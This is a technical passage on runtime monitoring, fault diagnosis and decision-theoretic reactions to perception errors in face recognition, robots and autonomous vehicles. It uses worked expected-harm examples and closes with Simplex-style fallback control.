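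In face recognition, people were better at catching models' false matches than their missed matches. For *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo had three people judge whether each of 543 pairs of photographs showed the same person. The set included 363 pairs that two face-recognition models had judged wrongly. On the 126 pairs of different people that the models had wrongly matched, the human panels were wrong 4.8% of the time. When a pair showed the same person, the panels were wrong about 30% of the time, and their mistakes tended to fall on pairs where the models had also failed.

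By the 2022 definition, most of the models' false matches were therefore non-human errors, while many of their missed matches were errors that people also made. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues also warn against treating "human error" as uniform. On the pairs that the models got wrong, the study's participants agreed with one another no better than chance. A system that sorts errors by whether a person would make them therefore has to specify which people, and needs their answers on similar images.

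Asking a person is worthwhile if they are likely to succeed where the machine failed. If people tend to fail on the same images, a human answer adds less, and another sensor or test may be better. The pipeline's categories can't guide this choice because they record how far apart two labels are, not whether a person would make the same mistake.

### Imperfect detection and the option of not answering

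Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates accept that their detector makes many mistakes. They argue that the pipeline as a whole can tolerate them because it changes an answer only when two classifiers agree that something serious is wrong, and because it repaired more errors than it introduced on all three tasks. This is correct for total error counts, but those counts weight every error equally, and the two researchers started from the premise that errors differ in the harm they do. On skin lesions, the pipeline reduced the total number of errors but did more harm than good if one missed malignancy is worse than 26 overcalls.

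For future versions, they propose adjusting the thresholds, taking the consequences of each mistake into account during training, and making the scores match real probabilities more closely. They also want to learn the error categories from the data, which would bring their work closer to the failure taxonomies of Gupta and colleagues. They plan to pass ambiguous cases to a person. *The Limitations of Data, ML & Us*, a set of summer-school slides by Baeza-Yates (2026), already includes this option. After detecting a critical error, the system can either flip the answer or return "I don't know".

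If the system withheld its answer for every flagged lesion in the skin images, it would withhold about 182 of 1,512 answers, or 12%. A doctor who reviewed those cases would find an error in two out of three, and the system would no longer turn any correct answer into a wrong one. How much the review helped would depend on the doctor (see the section on deferral). The other 193 errors would still go through unflagged.

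## Finding the cause and repairing the input

A camera can fail while every class score stays high. For example, if its software freezes and it keeps sending its last picture of an empty road, the object detector will keep reporting an empty road with the same confidence. The scores depend only on the picture, so they can't show that it is out of date. The system needs other evidence, such as the time stamps on the frames, a second sensor, its own movement, or intermediate results from inside the perception software. This evidence can also suggest a remedy, in this case restarting the camera.

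### Where sensor faults come from

In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort camera, lidar and radar faults by origin and suggest where a monitor should check for each kind. The last column of the table adds the repairs that are still possible for each origin.

| Origin | Examples | Where to look | Possible repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cracked lens, dead pixels, ageing lidar laser | Health indicators for each sensor | Masking the damaged region; another sensor |
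| Environment | Fog, glare, dirt on the lens, radar echoes off several surfaces | Health indicators; comparison between sensors | Cleaning; new exposure; a less affected sensor |
| Calibration | Camera knocked out of line, drift with temperature | Positions of the same object in different sensors | Recalibration; leaving out the misaligned sensor |
| Software | Frozen, late, missing or jumbled frames | Time stamps and frame order | Restart; discarding old frames |
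| Combination | Condensation in a cracked lens, worn lidar scanner in fog | No single dependable check | Usually another sensor or a fallback |

The same symptom can have several causes. Blur may come from a broken stabiliser, condensation or a drift in focal length, and wiping the lens helps only with condensation.

Possenti and colleagues also published software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded sensor data and labels each frame with the fault, the affected part and the severity. Its most severe setting for late camera frames delays the picture by 0.8 seconds, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres. Researchers can use the software to test diagnosis methods, but the team has not yet tested any with it. The team also has not calibrated the severity levels against real damaged sensors, so a method that recognises the artificial faults might still fail on real ones.

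### Learning where a camera fails

A robot can use a better sensor during training to learn where its cameras go wrong, and then work without that sensor. Rabiee and Biswas (2019), in *IVOA*, did this with a small wheeled robot that finds obstacles by matching points between two camera images. For training, they added a Kinect, a depth camera that uses infrared light. For each point on a grid on the floor ahead, a program asked both systems whether the space within 10 centimetres was free. It then cut out the matching patch of the camera image and labelled it:

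| Kinect | Cameras | Label for the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | Correct, no obstacle |
| Free | Obstacle | Phantom obstacle |
| Obstacle | Free | Missed obstacle |
| Obstacle | Obstacle | Correct, obstacle |

A neural network learned to predict the label from the patch alone. It processes each patch 20 times with random parts of the network switched off, and gives a label only where the answers vary little. The data came from 1.4 km of driving inside and outside several buildings, with separate drives for testing. Accuracy averaged about 90% over the four labels, and exceeded 96% once the researchers dropped the 30% of patches with the most variable answers. A working robot would still need a rule for how to treat the floor in those patches.

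Unlike the person-detection monitor described earlier, the method gives the position of the missed object. It also tolerates some confusion between labels, because the robot can compare the network's output with what its cameras reported. If the cameras reported free space and the network outputs "correct, obstacle", the cameras probably missed an obstacle.

The labels give the direction of an error but not its cause. To find causes, Rabiee and Biswas grouped the failures that the network had predicted most confidently, which produced one group of reflections and glare and another of dark strips at the foot of walls. They did this after the drives to help with debugging, and did not connect the network to the robot's planning or control. The robot also could not collect training labels in strong sun, where glare is likely to be common, because sunlight interferes with the Kinect's infrared.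 A lidar would avoid this problem but costs more.

### Comparing modules, and faults that look alike

Disagreements between modules that describe the same scene can help identify the faulty one. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, organise these disagreements in a diagnostic graph. Its nodes represent either possible faults, such as a wrong number of obstacles in the camera's output, or tests, such as comparing the camera's obstacles with the lidar's. Lines join each test to the faults that could make it fail. The pass or fail results of the tests at one moment are called the syndrome, and an algorithm looks for a set of faults that would explain it.

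Suppose a car has only a camera and a lidar, and only the lidar reports a deer. The comparison fails, but it would fail in the same way whether the camera missed a real deer or the lidar reported a phantom one. No algorithm can separate those explanations using that test alone. Adding a radar allows two more comparisons:

| What happened | Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar |
|---|---|---|---|
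| Camera misses a real deer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Lidar misses a real deer | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Radar reports a phantom deer | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Camera and lidar both miss a real deer | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The syndrome now separates the three single faults. But a radar phantom produces the same syndrome as a miss by both the camera and the lidar, and those two cases require opposite reactions.

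Antonante and colleagues call a graph κ-diagnosable if the syndrome always identifies the faults correctly when at most κ of them are active. For tests that compare two outputs, and can wrongly pass only when both are faulty, one of the conditions is

κ ≤ (N − 1) / 2

where N is the number of possible faults. Three possible faults allow κ = 1, as in the table, and a guarantee for two active faults needs at least five possible ones with enough tests between them. Adding sensors therefore helps slowly.

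Their basic algorithm chooses the smallest set of faults that explains the syndrome. In the deer example, it would choose one radar phantom over two misses, which is the less cautious explanation. A probabilistic version learns from examples how often each fault occurs and how reliable each test is, then finds the most likely explanation. This can decide between explanations that both fit the syndrome, but the choice may still be wrong because it relies on which sensors usually fail. Fog can impair a camera and a lidar together, so treating their misses as independent would underestimate the probability of a double miss.

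The team tested the method in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The ten scenes included an overturned lorry and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. Eighteen tests ran every 0.3 seconds. The probabilistic version took about a millisecond and classified 93.3% of the possible faults correctly, including those it rightly left unmarked. It found 67% of the real faults, and 85% of the faults it reported were real.

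A much simpler rule ranked the modules by reliability in advance and, whenever two disagreed, attributed the fault to the lower-ranked one. Its overall accuracy was close to the probabilistic version's, at 92.4%, although it reported more faults that weren't there. The simple rule was better at detecting that something was wrong, at 89.1% against 76.7%, because the probabilistic version sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. A system could sensibly raise the flag when any test fails, then use the graph only for diagnosis.

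The diagnosis is coarse. One category, "misdetection", covers both missed and phantom objects, so the system has to tell them apart by checking which module reported more obstacles. With ideal tests, the Apollo graph could identify any five simultaneous faults, but if tests can pass when something is wrong, there is no mathematical guarantee that it will identify even one.

In a separate simulated drive, a correct diagnosis disappeared as the car approached the hazard. A deer crossed the road, and the radar detected it but the camera didn't. The monitor identified the camera's miss 7.2 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view. The camera and lidar both missed the deer, so their outputs agreed and the alarm stopped for a time. A reaction policy that released the brakes whenever the alarm cleared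 would have let the car continue towards the deer. The simulated car did not respond to the alarm, so the test shows only that the alarm came early enough for the car to stop.

Diagnosis is easier after a driving violation, because it can use everything that happened up to that point, whereas a live monitor has to produce a diagnosis before the violation occurs. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems with Hypothesis Validation* (2026) describes an after-the-event method that examines the records around the violation and looks for the module whose behaviour best explains it, even if another module behaved oddly first.

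### Moving the camera to separate the explanations

Diagnostic graphs in this form depend on several sensors covering the same scene. A spacecraft may have only one camera, but it can turn that camera to distinguish damaged pixels from a dark region on the ground. The damaged pixels stay in the same place in the image, while the dark region shifts.

Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, turn this into a procedure. The system reduces recent camera output to six numbers, including the count of recognisable points, the count of points that stay still in the picture, and sharpness. For each possible fault, it predicts the range of values these numbers would take if that fault were present and the vehicle made a particular movement. This is the counterfactual part. It then compares the predictions with the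 observed numbers, r, and updates the weight w of each explanation by Bayes' rule:

new wᵢ = wᵢ × p(r | fault i, movement) / Σⱼ wⱼ × p(r | fault j, movement)

In an example with invented numbers, darkness, fast motion and lens damage start with equal weights as possible causes. The camera finds few recognisable points, which has a probability of 0.6 in darkness, 0.5 in fast motion and 0.2 with a damaged lens. The weights become 46%, 38% and 15%, making darkness the most likely cause. The camera then turns, and many points stay still in the picture. If that has a probability of 0.8 with a damaged lens and 0.05 with either of the other causes, the weight for lens damage rises to 74%.

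The system scores each candidate movement by how far the predicted numbers for each fault would be from the healthy numbers and from those for every other fault, so a movement with a high score should make the fault easier to identify. It gives more weight to likelier faults, subtracts a penalty for leaving the planned path, and searches for the movement with the highest total.

In a simulation of a spacecraft near the asteroid Apophis, the faults were unwanted rotation, a broken lens, and a region where extreme light hid the surface. Every method, including a plain set of thresholds, identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds. Only the version that chose its own movements identified mild faults. Moving at random worked less well, and the version that only observed missed the mild rotation.

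Han and colleagues report these results as individual runs, so there is no success rate to compare with the other methods. They assume only one fault at a time, which excludes the double miss in the deer example. The predictions and the test also came from the same kind of simulation, and the predictions would probably fit a real camera less well. A car can't experiment as freely, since it can't swerve to check whether a smudge is on the lens. It could change the exposure or run the lens washer, and the same calculation could in principle rank those actions.

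### Errors that arise after perception

A system can also see a scene correctly and draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) tested for this error in vision-language models that judged whether an excavator might hit a worker. The study used 355 pairs of edited photographs that differed only in whether the worker stood near the machine or well clear of it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, correctly identified 84.5% of the dangerous scenes but only 25.9% of the safe ones. A second small model, InternVL3.5-8B, answered "hazard" for every scene.

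To find out why, Zhou fitted simple classifiers to Qwen's internal activity. They tested whether that activity contained the worker, the excavator and the distance between them. Each wrong answer then went to the earliest stage at which the information was missing or wrong:

| Stage | False "hazard" answers | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: worker or excavator absent from the internal signals | 22 | 5 |
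| Relation: both present, but near and far confused | 47 | 21 |
| Reasoning: objects and distance right, answer wrong | 154 | 4 |
| Decision: remaining cases | 40 | 25 |

The study's definitions don't clearly separate reasoning errors from decision errors, which together account for 74% of the false hazard answers. Other tests support the conclusion that Qwen usually had the distance information but made too little use of it. With the worker edited out, it answered "hazard" for only 11% of the same scenes. Adding a distant worker raised its hazard score 2.4 times as much as moving that worker close to the machine.

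This diagnosis can't run live as it stands, because both the relation and the reasoning categories depend on knowing the right answer. When the internal signal indicates "far" and the model answers "hazard", a live system can detect the conflict but can't tell which is wrong. The signal was wrong for about a quarter of the edited photographs.

The conflict can still trigger a correction. Zhou adjusted Qwen's internal activity only when the signal indicated that the worker was far away, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. At the stronger setting, the share of safe scenes cleared rose from 21.7% to 57.5%, while the share of hazards caught fell from 85.6% to 77.5%. On 355 pairs, that means about 127 fewer false hazard answers and 29 more missed hazards. A stricter threshold that caught as many hazards would have cleared only 35.5% of the safe scenes, so the diagnosis helped. But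 on unedited photographs, the distance signal separated dangerous scenes from safe ones no better than chance. Both models are also far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, which may fail at different stages. The method needs access to a model's internal activity, so a customer who rents a closed model could not use it.

### Repairing the picture

Cleaning the lens or changing the exposure affects the light that reaches the sensor, so either can recover detail that no later processing could restore. Exposure involves a compromise. For an object moving sideways, the blur measure that Han and colleagues use reduces to

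blur in pixels = f × t × v / z

where f is the focal length in pixels, t the exposure time, v the object's speed and z its distance. With f = 1,000, a cyclist crossing at 5 metres per second, 10 metres ahead, blurs across 5 pixels in a 10-millisecond exposure and 20 pixels in a 40-millisecond one. Brightening a night scene this way can make a parked car easier to detect and a moving cyclist harder.

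Haze removal works on a picture that already exists. Haze reduces an object's contrast exponentially with distance, and by the usual definition the visibility V is the distance at which 2% remains. The share left at distance r is

exp(−3.912 × r / V)

At a visibility of 100 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps 14% of its contrast. Software can restore the contrast by multiplying it by seven, but this also multiplies the camera's noise by seven. Although the restored picture contains no information that the hazy one lacked, it may still help a network trained on clear pictures because it looks more like them. A filter that removes noise can also erase a distant pedestrian a few pixels wide.

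Looking again at higher resolution helps if the object was too small to recognise. In Zhou's study, only 22 of 263 false hazard answers came from the perception stage, so higher resolution could have prevented few of them. Resolution also seemed to matter little in a rough comparison, where Qwen cleared 25.9% of the safe scenes at its default resolution and 21.7% in later runs with a capped resolution and slightly different scoring.

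None of these diagnosis studies ran the same scenes with and without image repair and counted the dangerous and needless manoeuvres, so they don't show that repair leads to safer decisions. Most of them, like the monitoring studies discussed earlier, didn't test any reaction. Zhou's correction did change decisions, but it altered the model, not the image. The case for image repair in a moving vehicle is therefore based mostly on the physics of each fault, and that case is good for a dirty lens but weaker for thick fog.

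### Switching to another sensor or model

A backup sensor works best when the cause of the error affects only one kind of sensor. Low sun can blind a camera while a radar keeps measuring distances. Possenti and colleagues warn that this independence can fail for three of their five categories. Software faults can delay or freeze a sensor's data before the system combines it with data from other sensors. A calibration fault shifts a sensor's measurements while the sensor appears healthy, so changing the sensor's weight does not correct the objects' positions. A combined fault may look like ordinary clutter, and the system may accept it as real.

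The backup also has to cover the right part of the scene. In the deer simulation, correctly diagnosing the camera and then switching to lidar would have failed at close range, because the lidar also missed the deer.

Changing the model while keeping the camera can help if the fault is in the processing. In one scene from Rabiee and Biswas, their main obstacle detector missed a blank wall that a second stereo method found. Both methods mistook a reflection on the floor for a hole, so switching methods would have corrected only the missed wall. Antonante and colleagues similarly note that two classifiers trained on similar data may give the same wrong label, in which case comparing them would not reveal the error.

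### When the diagnosis is wrong

A wrong diagnosis can do more damage than no diagnosis. If a car attributes the disagreement over the deer to a radar phantom and excludes the radar, it discards the only output that contains the deer. In the Apollo tests, about one in seven of the faults the monitor reported was not present, so a car that excluded every output reported as faulty would sometimes have removed a sound one. The monitor also missed a third of the real faults, and the car would have kept using those outputs.

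Repairing an image for the wrong fault wastes time if the repair has no effect, and is more dangerous if it makes the image look better. Removing haze from a frozen frame produces a clear view of a stretch of road the car has already passed. Smoothing an undamaged image after a false alarm may remove detail that the detector was using correctly.

Some repairs also test the diagnosis. If a spray of washer fluid clears the blur, the cause was probably dirt. If the blur remains, the system should treat dirt as a less likely cause. This works when the repair is quick and harmless and the system repeats its checks afterwards. Until those checks pass, the car should keep the lower speed or longer following distance it adopted when the prediction was flagged. It should also keep the original sensor data so that it can undo a repair that made things worse.

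## Choosing a reaction when the diagnosis is uncertain

After a prediction is flagged, the evidence usually fits several possible errors. Decision theory offers a rule for choosing a reaction in this situation. For each reaction, the system multiplies the probability of each possible error by the harm the reaction would do if that error had occurred, then adds up the results. It chooses the reaction with the lowest total. Unlike acting on the most likely error alone, this rule accounts for how much harm would follow if a less likely error had occurred.

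### From the reject option to several reactions

The rule comes from work on machines for reading printed characters. Chow (1957) treated reading as a decision problem, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described the best rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. Researchers now call declining to answer the reject option.

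In the simplest version, a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and declining costs c. If the best answer has probability p of being right, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the classifier should decline when

1 − p > c

With c = 0.2, the system should answer only if p is at least 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on whether p reaches this threshold, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A rough estimate of p is therefore good enough if it falls on the correct side.

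When some errors are worse than others, the classifier finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and declines to answer if that loss exceeds the loss from declining. The 1-in-27 figure for skin lesions comes from the same kind of comparison. If missing a malignancy is w times as bad as removing a benign lesion, removal is the better choice once the probability of malignancy exceeds 1 / (w + 1).

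A vehicle has more than one alternative to trusting its camera, and none of them has a fixed cost. Slowing down does little harm if the camera was right, but it may not be enough if a pedestrian is already close. The constant c therefore has to become a table of harms:

expected harm of reaction a = Σₜ P(t | flag, diagnosis) × H(a, t)

Here t is the error type (including "prediction correct"), P is the probability of t given the flag and any diagnosis, and H(a, t) is the harm reaction a causes when the error type is t.

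The harms depend on the system and its current situation. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues note in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* that a railway component can usually go into a safe stopped state after repeated rejections, but stopping is not an option in aerospace. Ferreira and colleagues describe research in which obstacle-detection errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances, so a car would need to update its table as it drives.

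### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. After a flag, a car can carry on, slow down and look again, or stop.

| | Prediction correct | Object missed | Camera impaired | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the flag | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | |
| Harm of carrying on | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 140 |
| Harm of slowing | 2 | 100 | 10 | 13.4 |
| Harm of stopping | 20 | 10 | 30 | 21 |

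The figure for slowing is 0.70 × 2 + 0.10 × 100 + 0.20 × 10 = 13.4. Without further diagnosis, the car should slow after every flag. Carrying on is by far the worst choice, even though the camera is probably right.

Now add an error type classifier that gives the right label 80% of the time, whatever the true type, and divides its mistakes evenly between the other two labels. The obvious way to use it is to obey it: carry on if the label is "correct", stop if it is "missed", and slow if it is "impaired". Each of these would be the best reaction if the label were certain. The expected harm has three parts:

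- Prediction correct: 0.70 × (0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 2) = 1.54
- Object missed: 0.10 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100) = 11.8
- Camera impaired: 0.20 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 + 0.1 × 30) = 6.2

The total is 19.5, so the car would be safer with no classifier. About half of this harm comes from cases where the camera has missed an object, the classifier labels the prediction "correct", and the car carries on. This happens after only one flag in a hundred.

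The expected-harm rule uses the same label as evidence and accounts for the classifier's error rate. The table below shows how much each combination of label and reaction adds to the total expected harm. For example, carrying on after the label "correct" adds 0.10 × 0.1 × 1,000 for missed objects and 0.20 × 0.1 × 200 for impaired cameras, or 14 altogether.

| Label | Share of flags | Carry on | Slow | Stop | Best reaction |
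|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 59% | 14.0 | 2.3 | 11.9 | Slow |
| "Missed" | 17% | 84.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 | Stop |
| "Impaired" | 24% | 42.0 | 2.7 | 6.3 | Slow |

Choosing the best reaction in each row gives an expected harm of 2.32 + 2.80 + 2.74, or about 7.9. A perfect diagnosis would reduce it to 0.70 × 0 + 0.10 × 10 + 0.20 × 10 = 3.0.

The rule and literal obedience differ only when the label is "correct". The camera is then 95% likely to be right, but the 5% chance that it is wrong is enough to make slowing down worthwhile. The classifier would have to be about 98% accurate for carrying on to be the better choice. It would have to be more than 87% accurate for literal obedience to do better than slowing every time.

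The harm depends on which mistakes the classifier makes as well as how often it makes them. Suppose the classifier is still 80% accurate but, when it mislabels a missed object, always calls it "impaired". The car then slows where it would sometimes have carried on, and the harm from following the labels literally falls from 19.5 to 10.5. The rate at which an error type classifier labels missed objects "correct" is probably the first number to look at when building one.

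### When a diagnosis adds nothing

In the example, using the diagnosis properly reduced the expected harm by 5.5. A theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967 explains why proper use of free information can never increase it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces a closely related argument back to Hosiasson in 1931. Stated for harms, the central step is

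Σ over labels of the lowest harm for that label ≤ the lowest harm from using one reaction for all labels

A policy that chooses the best reaction for each label does at least as well as one that uses the same reaction for every label, because it can choose that same reaction each time. The two do equally well only if one reaction is best after every label, and in that case the diagnosis doesn't help in choosing a reaction.

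Sometimes the diagnosis doesn't affect the choice because one reaction is best for every type of error. If a delivery robot on an empty pavement can stop with almost no harm, it should stop whatever the error is. The diagnosis can also make no difference because the classifier is too weak. With the numbers above and evenly divided mistakes, slowing is best after every label unless the classifier is at least 48% accurate. A classifier with 45% accuracy is better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time, but it never changes the reaction. Distinguishing two types of error that call for the same reaction helps only if they need different repairs afterwards. A design team can check all this from the harm table before training anything.

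Literal obedience made things worse because it breaks a condition of Good's theorem. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth shows that the theorem assumes people are completely certain they will update their probabilities correctly after learning something. Without that certainty, it can be rational to refuse even free and relevant information. Neth is writing about people, but an engineering team can be in the same position. If it cannot measure how often its classifier confuses error types, it may have good reason to leave the classifier out.

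### When a diagnosis comes too late

Good's theorem also assumes that gathering information has no drawbacks, but in a moving car it takes time. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) describes Protos, a program that handles this problem in emergency medicine. Protos refines the probability of an illness step by step, while the value of treating the patient falls with each second of delay. Before each step, it estimates whether the improvement in the decision will be worth the wait. If not, it recommends a treatment.

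In one simulated case, a patient had either a life-threatening breathing problem that required dangerous ventilation therapy or a minor reaction. Protos stopped calculating after 20 seconds and recommended against the therapy. The full calculation supported the same recommendation. When Horvitz and Rutledge made delay less harmful, Protos continued for 40 seconds. By then, even the highest possible probability of the life-threatening problem was too low to justify the therapy, so more calculation could not have changed the recommendation.

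The same reasoning limits how long the car should wait. Suppose that it stays at full speed while the classifier runs and that, if the camera has missed an object, each tenth of a second adds 20 to the harm of every reaction. A missed object has a probability of 0.10, so each tenth of a second adds 2 to the expected harm. The diagnosis reduces expected harm by 5.5, so it is worth waiting up to about 0.28 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres. A classifier that took half a second would add 10 to the expected harm, which is more than the diagnosis removes.

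Harm doesn't always grow this steadily. *Time-Critical Reasoning* distinguishes urgency, where every moment of delay adds harm, from a deadline, where delay does little harm up to a point and a great deal after it. For a car approaching a pedestrian, the deadline is the last point at which it can brake and stop in time. Braking after that cannot prevent the collision, even if the diagnosis is perfect.

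The car can often start slowing as soon as the monitor raises the flag and run the classifier while it slows. In the worked example this sacrifices very little, since slowing is the right reaction to two of the three labels and the start of a stop for the third. It works because a car that has slowed can easily speed up again. Swerving is much harder to undo, so there is a stronger case for waiting for the diagnosis before doing it.

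### Rare errors with poorly known probabilities

The probabilities in the table would have to come from records of earlier flags, and there may be few such records. A rough estimate is sometimes enough, though. If the chance of an impaired camera stays at 20%, slowing remains the best reaction without a diagnosis as long as the chance of a missed object is no more than 17%. A team that could only place the chance of a missed object between 3% and 15% would therefore still choose slowing.

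Treating an estimate as exact is risky when the true value might lie on either side of a threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A car's safety system could similarly require stronger evidence for continuing than for slowing down.

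Rare and very harmful errors are the hardest case. In the example, slowing is better than stopping by 7.6. If there were another type of error for which slowing was 50,000 worse than stopping, stopping would become the better choice once that error caused more than about one flag in 6,600. A team that finds no such error in n flags can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 3/n. It would therefore need about 20,000 flags, with a confirmed cause for each, to show that slowing was still the better choice. A large fleet might collect that many, but a research project would not.

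One cautious solution is to use the highest rate consistent with the data until more data arrive. In this example, that would mean stopping after every flag and accepting the extra 7.6 each time, which adds up quickly if most flags are false alarms. The list of error types also needs an entry for errors that nobody has thought of, because a classifier trained on three labels will assign one of those labels to a fourth kind of error. Gupta and colleagues keep a separate list of possible new failures, which is a reasonable starting point for estimating how common these errors are.

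### Planning for the worst case

If the probabilities are hard to know, the policy could ignore them and choose the reaction whose worst result is least bad. In the example, the worst results are 1,000 for carrying on, 100 for slowing and 30 for stopping. The car would therefore stop after every flag, even if 999 out of 1,000 flags were false alarms. Stopping that often would reduce availability too much for most vehicles.

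Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) developed a milder version in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. Their method produces a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It then picks the action with the best worst-case outcome across those answers. They prove that this is the right approach for someone who wants the highest benefit that can be guaranteed with that probability. The expected-harm rule is right for someone who wants the best average result, provided the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that things given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

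A comparison of the two approaches used chest X-rays, with four possible conditions and four possible actions. The expected-value rule recommended no action for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19, compared with less than 10% for the worst-case method. The worst-case method's average benefit was less than 5% lower.

This looks like strong evidence against the expected-harm rule, but much of the result probably comes from the scores. The table that Kiyani and colleagues used awards 10 points for leaving a healthy patient alone and 4 for sending that patient for more tests. For a patient with COVID-19, it awards 0 for no action and 8 for tests. If p is the probability of COVID-19 and the patient is otherwise healthy, doing nothing scores higher than testing when

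10(1 − p) > 4(1 − p) + 8p

which is true for any p below 43%. Few doctors would send somebody home untested with a 40% chance of a serious infectious disease. If leaving COVID-19 untreated scored −100 instead of 0, the limit would fall to about 5%. The experiment does show that the worst-case method gives some protection when a table understates a harm, and that is a real advantage, because tables often will.

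This method also has a weakness, because it ignores anything left off the list. In the driving example, when the label is "correct", the probabilities are 94.9% for a correct prediction, 3.4% for an impaired camera and 1.7% for a missed object. If the most likely types on the list must add up to at least 90%, the list contains only "correct" and the car carries on. At 95%, the list also includes the impaired camera and the car slows. At 99%, it includes all three types and the car stops. The reaction therefore depends on the required percentage, which is no easier to justify than a harm score.

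A guarantee that holds on average can also hold when one of the reactions is dangerous. Suppose a car slows after 90% of flags, with a bad result 2% of the time, and stops after the other 10%, with a bad result 30% of the time. Overall, only 4.8% of its reactions turn out badly, which meets a 5% limit even though the stops are hazardous. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the limit to hold separately for every action. On the same X-ray collection, its method chose quarantine for 2.72% of patients, while the methods it was compared with never did. It also made fewer critical errors, but its guaranteed benefit was slightly lower than that of the 2025 method.

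Separate guarantees suit a reaction policy well because it has only a few reactions and some are much riskier than others. But both methods are tuned on a sample of past cases, and the guarantees hold only if new cases resemble that sample. Cases involving an unknown object or a new kind of sensor fault may not resemble it.

Some decision rules use a range of probabilities for each error instead of a single number. *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) shows that, under several plausible rules of this kind, it can be right to avoid free evidence before a decision. A car that followed such a rule might therefore do better, by the rule's standard, with its error type classifier switched off.

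### Can harms share one scale?

The expected-harm rule adds harms that seem impossible to compare, such as a pedestrian's injury and a late bus. Any choice of relative weights looks arbitrary, and many people find it offensive to weigh such harms against each other.

One reply is that people already make such comparisons when they accept small risks. Horvitz and Rutledge measured the harm of delayed treatment in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death. They asked a decision-maker what chance of death they would accept to be rid of the illness at once, then repeated the question for later and later treatment. The difference between two answers measures the harm of the delay. This is a sensible way to find out which risks people would accept for themselves, but it is less convincing for a car, which imposes much of the risk on pedestrians who have not agreed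 to it.

A designer can also set a limit instead of an exchange rate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, consider cases where the loss from an error and the penalty for declining have different physical units. The designer can maximise the number of answers while keeping their average loss below a target, or minimise that loss while still answering a given share of cases. They prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, a threshold on expected loss. A car company could similarly minimise injuries while allowing no more than one needless stop per 1,000 kilometres.

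A limit on needless stops still implies a relative weight between stops and injuries, because the company is refusing one more needless stop that would prevent a certain amount of injury. The proof also covers only the choice between answering and declining, and the different errors still need scores relative to one another. However, a limit does give a regulator a number to debate and check.

The scores may not need to be very precise either, especially if the system has a usable diagnosis. In the worked example without a classifier, multiplying all the harms of a missed object by 1.9 is enough to change the best reaction from slowing to stopping. With the 80% classifier, the best reaction to each label stays the same whether those harms are a quarter as large or nearly five times as large, so people who disagree widely about how bad a missed pedestrian is could still agree on what the car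 should do.

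## Automatic fallback: slowing, stopping or pulling over

To slow or stop, the car needs software that can carry out the manoeuvre safely while its camera may be unreliable. The standard design for this is Simplex, which Seto and colleagues described in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software on a running system. In Simplex, a high-performance controller does the normal work, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when the system gets close to an unsafe state (Tsai and Hariri, 2026, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*). Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance.

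### When to switch, and when to switch back

The simple controller can't recover from every situation, so a Simplex design needs a safe set, which contains every state from which the simple controller can still prevent harm. Before each step, the switch predicts the state that the advanced controller's next command would lead to. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over immediately.

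Suppose the simple controller does nothing except brake in its lane. For a stationary obstacle ahead, the car is inside the safe set when

gap > v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the right-hand side is 20.2 metres. If the switch makes ten decisions a second, the car covers another 1.4 metres before the next one, so the switch has to act at 21.6 metres. It must do so even if the advanced controller was about to brake anyway, which means that some interventions are needless. A more capable simple controller has a larger safe set and causes fewer of them.

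Returning to normal operation needs a stricter condition than leaving it. If the advanced controller regained control at a gap of 21.8 metres, the two controllers might alternate several times a second. Designers usually require a larger gap, such as 30 metres, or a period without new alarms.

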